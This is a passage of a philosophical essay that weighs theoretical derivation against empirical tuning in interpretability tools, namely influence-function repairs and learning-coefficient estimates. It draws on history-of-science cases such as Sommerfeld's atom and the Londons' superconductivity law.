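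McMullin's favourite example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added elliptical orbits and the effects of relativity, and McMullin saw both changes as the removal of idealisations. Schindler objects that the history doesn't fit. Physicists had known since 1887 that a line in the spectrum of hydrogen was double, and Sommerfeld wanted to explain why. He kept the circular orbits alongside the elliptical ones, and even considered circles more likely. Einstein called the result a revelation. Sommerfeld's formula for the splitting was correct, although the model turned out to be badly wrong.

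A correction can therefore seem to follow naturally from a theory only in hindsight. Damping could easily come to be seen this way. Koh and Liang used it in 2017 because their Hessian had negative eigenvalues, and the derivation from the PBRF came five years later. Sommerfeld's formula also shows that a repaired theory can give the right numbers for the wrong reasons, as the layer-by-layer matrix did in the two-weight network.

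*Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan, 2019) uses examples from economics to raise a different problem with McMullin's criterion, which treats removing an idealisation as putting back something the modeller left out. The missing factors often interact with those already in the model, so adding them changes the rest and the modeller has to rebuild the model. Linearised networks are a clear case. Their theory identifies the false assumption, that the kernel stays fixed. But once the kernel can change, the closed-form solution for training no longer holds, and that solution was the main reason for linearising the network.

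### Theory as one tool among several

In *The tool box of science*, Cartwright, Shomar and Suárez (1995) doubted that scientists usually build working models by correcting a theory. Their example was the model of superconductivity that Fritz and Heinz London published in 1935.

A superconductor carries current without resistance below some very low temperature. Physicists had described this with an equation in which the electric field determines how fast the current changes. Combined with Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, it gives

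∇ × Λ(dJ/dt) = −(1/c)(dH/dt).

Here J is the current density, H the magnetic field, c the speed of light and Λ a constant that depends on the material. The symbol ∇ × measures how much a quantity circulates around each point. If there was no current at the start, integrating over time gives

∇ × ΛJ = −(1/c)(H − H₀),

where H₀ is the magnetic field that was in the metal before it cooled. According to this equation, that field should stay frozen inside. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor expels it. The Londons removed H₀ and proposed

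∇ × ΛJ = −H/c

as a fundamental law.

Cartwright and colleagues argue that electromagnetic theory gave no reason to remove H₀. The Londons changed the equation because of what the experiment had found, and theory was one of several tools they used. They neither added a correction that the theory required nor revised an assumption in the old derivation.

French and Ladyman replied in 1997 that theory had contributed much more. As Potters recounts in *Stabilization of Phenomenon and Meaning*, they argued that the Londons relied on Maxwell's equations to derive the new law, and that the first equation above follows from both the old and new models. Suárez and Cartwright defended the original reading in *Theories* (2007), though they also regretted that models are not derived from theory.

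Potters thinks both sides got the history wrong. They assumed the experiment had shown the Londons that a superconductor is a kind of diamagnet (a material that shields its interior from magnetic fields). They also assumed that this idea led to the new law. But the Londons mentioned diamagnets only at the end of their paper, and Fritz London said thermodynamic work by Gorter and Casimir had also been decisive. Potters warns that anyone who chooses a historical case to support a philosophical claim may notice only the parts that fit.

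People could have the same argument about influence functions. Damping, K-FAC and random projection came from outside the theory, but all three keep its basic form, an inverse curvature matrix between two gradients. Unlike historians, machine-learning researchers can remove one part of a method and measure the effect.

Even so, the credit each part gets in such experiments can depend on the order in which the parts are added. If two repairs fix the same flaw, the one added second will seem to do nothing. Chang and colleagues, for example, measured what a curvature matrix added after they had scaled the gradients to length one. Both changes reduce the weight of unusually large gradient components, so the matrix might have seemed more important if they had applied it first.

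### Evidence that went into the repair

The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed a thought experiment about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down the same hundred results before the first toss and is right about the first 99. Most people would trust the second person's prediction for the last toss far more, although both have written the same list.

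John Worrall explains the importance of prediction through free parameters, which are quantities that a theory leaves open. *Prediction versus Accommodation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his example of the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate the wavelength by shining the light through two slits and measuring the pattern of bright and dark fringes. The fringes then support the claim that light is a wave with this wavelength, but only if there are other reasons to believe light is a wave. If the same wavelength correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports the wave theory itself.

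Damping strength is a free parameter in this sense. If a researcher chooses the value that gives the highest LDS, the score is a reason to prefer that value to the others, assuming the formula is sound, but it adds little support for the formula itself.

The comparison with light also shows a weakness of damping. Physicists can measure the wavelength of sodium light in several ways and should get the same answer each time. Damping strength doesn't describe anything in the network that a second kind of experiment could measure, and the PBRF can be defined for any positive value. Because the theory allows the best value to differ between networks, finding the same value in two networks would be little evidence for it.

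Critics have found cases where evidence strongly supports a hypothesis built to fit it. In Colin Howson's example, an urn holds an unknown proportion of black tickets. We draw many tickets, replacing each one, and estimate the proportion from the draws. The draws support the estimate well, even though we used them to make it. The example works because nobody doubts the background theory that each draw is random and independent. The background theory of influence functions is in doubt for deep networks.

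Jarrett Leplin objects that a theory's standing shouldn't depend on what its inventor knew or intended. Worrall answers that the inventor's state of mind is only a clue to what matters, which is whether anyone needed the evidence to arrive at the theory. This test can be applied to each term of TRAK separately. Park and colleagues' derivation includes the matrix R, so they needed the scores on CIFAR-2 to decide to drop it. Those scores therefore justify dropping R on that dataset but don't support the derivation. But the derivation already contained the inverse matrix, so the collapse of the LDS when that matrix is removed is evidence for the theory.

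### How tuning can mislead

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory will differ slightly from most measurements. A theory with enough adjustable parameters can match the measurements more closely by fitting their errors, but it will then do worse on new data.

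Reporting only the best of several versions of a method inflates its score, and the early tests of influence functions were small enough for this to matter. Basu and colleagues computed each correlation from only 40 training images. At that sample size, the best of ten independent versions of a worthless method would score about 0.25 on average. Ten similar damping values would give similar scores, so the best of them would be less inflated. The LDS is also less vulnerable, because it usually uses models retrained on 100 or more subsets of the training data and averages over many test inputs.

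Checking the chosen settings on fresh data from the same task protects against this kind of error, but not against choosing settings that work only on that task. For example, TRAK's factor 1 − p helped on CIFAR-2, but testing it on more photographs of cats and dogs would not have shown that it made results worse in the language model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned.

### Where each repair came from

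The table applies these criteria to nine repairs. "Before" means researchers had an argument for the repair before they knew it worked, and "after" means the argument came later.

| Repair | Origin | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Damping | Borrowed from numerical methods, with the strength set by trial or rule of thumb | After: in use by 2017, derived from the PBRF in 2022 |
| Gauss–Newton matrix | Borrowed from optimisation | Before, as a matrix without negative curvature; after, as part of the PBRF |
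| PBRF | Derived, by analysing what the damped formula computes | After the formula had failed against retraining |
| Choice of temperature | Watanabe's value derived; the values used for language models found by trial | Before for Watanabe's value; after, and incomplete, for the others |
| Localisation | Designed for the LLC estimator, with the strength of the pull set by trial | Before, as a way to study one solution; no proof yet that it gives the right coefficient |
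| Preconditioning | Borrowed from optimisers | Before, as a remedy for uneven curvature; after, from tests on deep linear networks |
| Expansion at trained parameters | Borrowed from the infinite-width theory, by analogy | Mostly after, and only for infinitely wide models and suitable tasks |
| Random projection | Borrowed from a theorem about distances, with the dimension set by trial | Before for distances; after, in 2026, for the inverse matrix |
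| Averaging over models | Borrowed from statistics, with the details found by trial | Before, as a way to reduce noise; for the details, only the higher LDS |

Several "borrowed" repairs came with an argument from the theory of optimisation or statistics, but they usually lacked one about the quantity that the tool is supposed to measure. For example, the theorem behind random projection is correct but doesn't cover the inverse matrix in TRAK.

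Most of the repairs also added a setting that someone has to choose. An LLC estimate depends on the temperature, the strength of the pull, the step size and the length of the run. By Worrall's standard, each setting that a researcher chooses by looking at the results reduces the evidence those results can provide.

A justification that comes late can still have value. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They devised this hypothesis to explain the anomaly, but it also implied that there was another planet to find, and astronomers found Neptune.

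Some of the late justifications in the table have consequences that can be tested in the same way. Hu and colleagues show how large a random projection must be for a given curvature matrix and damping strength, so users can check the claim on networks that weren't used to develop it. The PBRF can also be tested, because gradient descent can compute it without the influence formula. The justification for running LLC estimates far from Watanabe's temperature is weaker. Chen and Murfet explain why estimates at different temperatures measure different things, but their explanation doesn't give a reason to set nβ to 30, as Urdshals and colleagues did.

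### Could empirical research have produced the same tools?

Even if a theory led to a useful tool, people might have found an equally good one with less effort by trial and error. For example, they could plausibly have arrived at modern attribution methods without considering leave-one-out retraining or a Hessian. They could have started with the idea that two texts are related if they push the model's parameters in the same direction, which gives the dot product of their gradients. Anyone who tried this would soon notice that texts with long gradients dominate the results, and would divide by the gradients' lengths. In Chang and colleagues' test on C4, this division alone brought most of the improvement.

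The next step would be to remove whatever most gradients have in common. Data analysts routinely do this by whitening, which uses a matrix of average products. For gradients, that matrix is much the same as the one Chang and colleagues used to approximate the Gauss–Newton matrix. An empirical researcher might also have thought of the adjustment they made for what the test questions had in common.

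One can also easily imagine a simple alternative to the LLC that needs no algebraic geometry. A researcher who suspected that simple solutions tolerate damage could add noise to the weights, or round them off, and record how much the loss rises. The standard estimator did something close to this in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, where random noise caused nearly all of the sampler's movement.

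Many of the repairs in the table support the same view. The K-FAC approximation and RMSProp preconditioning came from people who wanted to train networks faster, and would exist even if nobody had thought of influence functions or learning coefficients. When theory and experiment conflicted, as with the matrix R in TRAK, researchers went with the experimental results.

The history of the simpler rivals weakens this argument. The keyword formula BM25 dates from the 1990s and was developed independently of influence functions. But TracIn appeared in 2020, three years after Koh and Liang made the influence of training examples a research topic in deep learning, and its own derivation uses a first-order approximation. Gradient cosine is a variant of the same idea. These methods show that a simple formula can compete with a complicated one, but not what researchers would have invented without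 the theory.

Datamodels, which uses no gradient formula, is the closest thing to a purely empirical method on the same test. On the four tasks where Park and colleagues compared it with TRAK, TRAK had a higher LDS with 125 to 275 times less computation. Nearly all of TRAK's score depends on its inverse matrix, so simple gradient similarity would not have been an adequate replacement on this test. The case for empirical research is stronger for finding related text than for predicting retraining.

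Theory also contributed things that are hard to get by trial and error, including a definition of what the tool should measure. This matters less for influence functions, because "remove the example and train again" is a definition that needs no calculus. Researchers could have tuned a formula against retraining without knowing where the formula came from. The definition matters more for the learning coefficient, because an experimenter who added noise to the weights would get a number that depended on the amount of noise, and would have no reason to look for an exponent that didn't depend on it.

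Theory also provides known answers to check estimates against. Because mathematicians have a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland could show that plain SGLD underestimates the coefficient on the most degenerate solutions. Experiments on transformers could not have revealed this, because nobody knows a transformer's true learning coefficient. Influence functions benefit less from theory in this respect, because researchers can check them by retraining the model, at least when it is small enough.

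The most valuable thing a theory could do for safety research would be to show where a tool fails before anyone relies on it. Zhang and Zhang's proof about wide networks with little regularisation does this. So does the infinite-width theorem, which implies that a network must lose any advantage over its kernel if it becomes wide enough, as Vyas and colleagues later observed. Trial and error finds such failures only where somebody can check the tool's answer, and checking by retraining isn't feasible for a frontier model.

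But theorists have often explained failures that experimenters had already found. Basu and colleagues reported poor correlations in 2020, a year before Zhang and Zhang published their proof. Yu and colleagues found by experiment that TRAK's factor 1 − p causes trouble in fine-tuned language models, a problem theorists had not warned users about.

### What a fair comparison of costs would include

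The published comparisons measure the computation needed to run a finished method. Park and colleagues, for example, measure it in minutes on a graphics processor. These comparisons leave out the researchers' time and the failed experiments that went into developing each method, so they don't show whether purely empirical research would have taken fewer resources.

Other people had also already developed much of the theory that interpretability researchers used. Hampel wanted robust estimators, Watanabe wanted to compare statistical models, and Hironaka proved his theorem on singularities as pure mathematics. Interpretability researchers only had to adapt these results. This makes the past record look good for theory, but it is a poor guide to how much new theory would achieve for the effort, because somebody would have to develop that theory from the beginning. The same is true of the borrowed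 engineering, since other people had already developed K-FAC before researchers used it for influence functions.

### What researchers say theory is worth

Doubts about the practical value of theory are older than deep learning, as Cook's 1986 complaint about Hampel's construction shows. Joar Skalse made a more fundamental criticism of singular learning theory in 2023, arguing that it doesn't explain why neural networks generalise to data they haven't seen. The theory implies that Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low learning coefficient. Explaining generalisation also requires showing that these are the solutions that suit real tasks, which depends on how a network's parameters correspond to the functions it can compute.

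Lau and colleagues replied with their one-weight example. They concede that the coefficient can be arbitrary in a contrived model, but not that it is arbitrary in real networks. Defenders of the theory also point out that the estimated coefficient usually starts near zero and rises during training, as one would expect if networks learn simple solutions first. This is suggestive, but it concerns the order in which networks learn things, and Skalse asked why the things they learn work on new data. His objection stands until somebody proves a link between low coefficients and the functions that generalise. It matters less when the LLC is used as a diagnostic, since a measurement can be useful even if the theory behind it doesn't explain generalisation.

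The researchers who developed the LLC into an interpretability tool defend it on safety grounds. They argue that much of the danger from AI lies in sudden, unwanted changes to a model's capabilities or values during training. A benchmark can detect such a change only if somebody has thought to test for it, whereas the LLC might reveal one that nobody was looking for. They also value the learning coefficient because it follows from a theory and wasn't invented for the purpose. They accept that the estimator needs careful tuning, and they care more about whether it ranks solutions correctly than about the exact values it gives.

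The argument about unknown changes is a good reason to want a tool like this. The argument from theory is weaker, because the exponent follows from the theory, while the estimates for language models come from settings that researchers found by trial. The exponent deserves more credit than the estimates under both McMullin's and Worrall's criteria.

Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations in interpretability. One studies how models develop during training, and another, more pragmatic one uses proxy tasks to work towards safety interventions. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they count opportunity cost among the field's risks. They also describe recent calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. Tuned estimates can meet that standard just as derived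 ones can, provided researchers fix the settings before they run the test.
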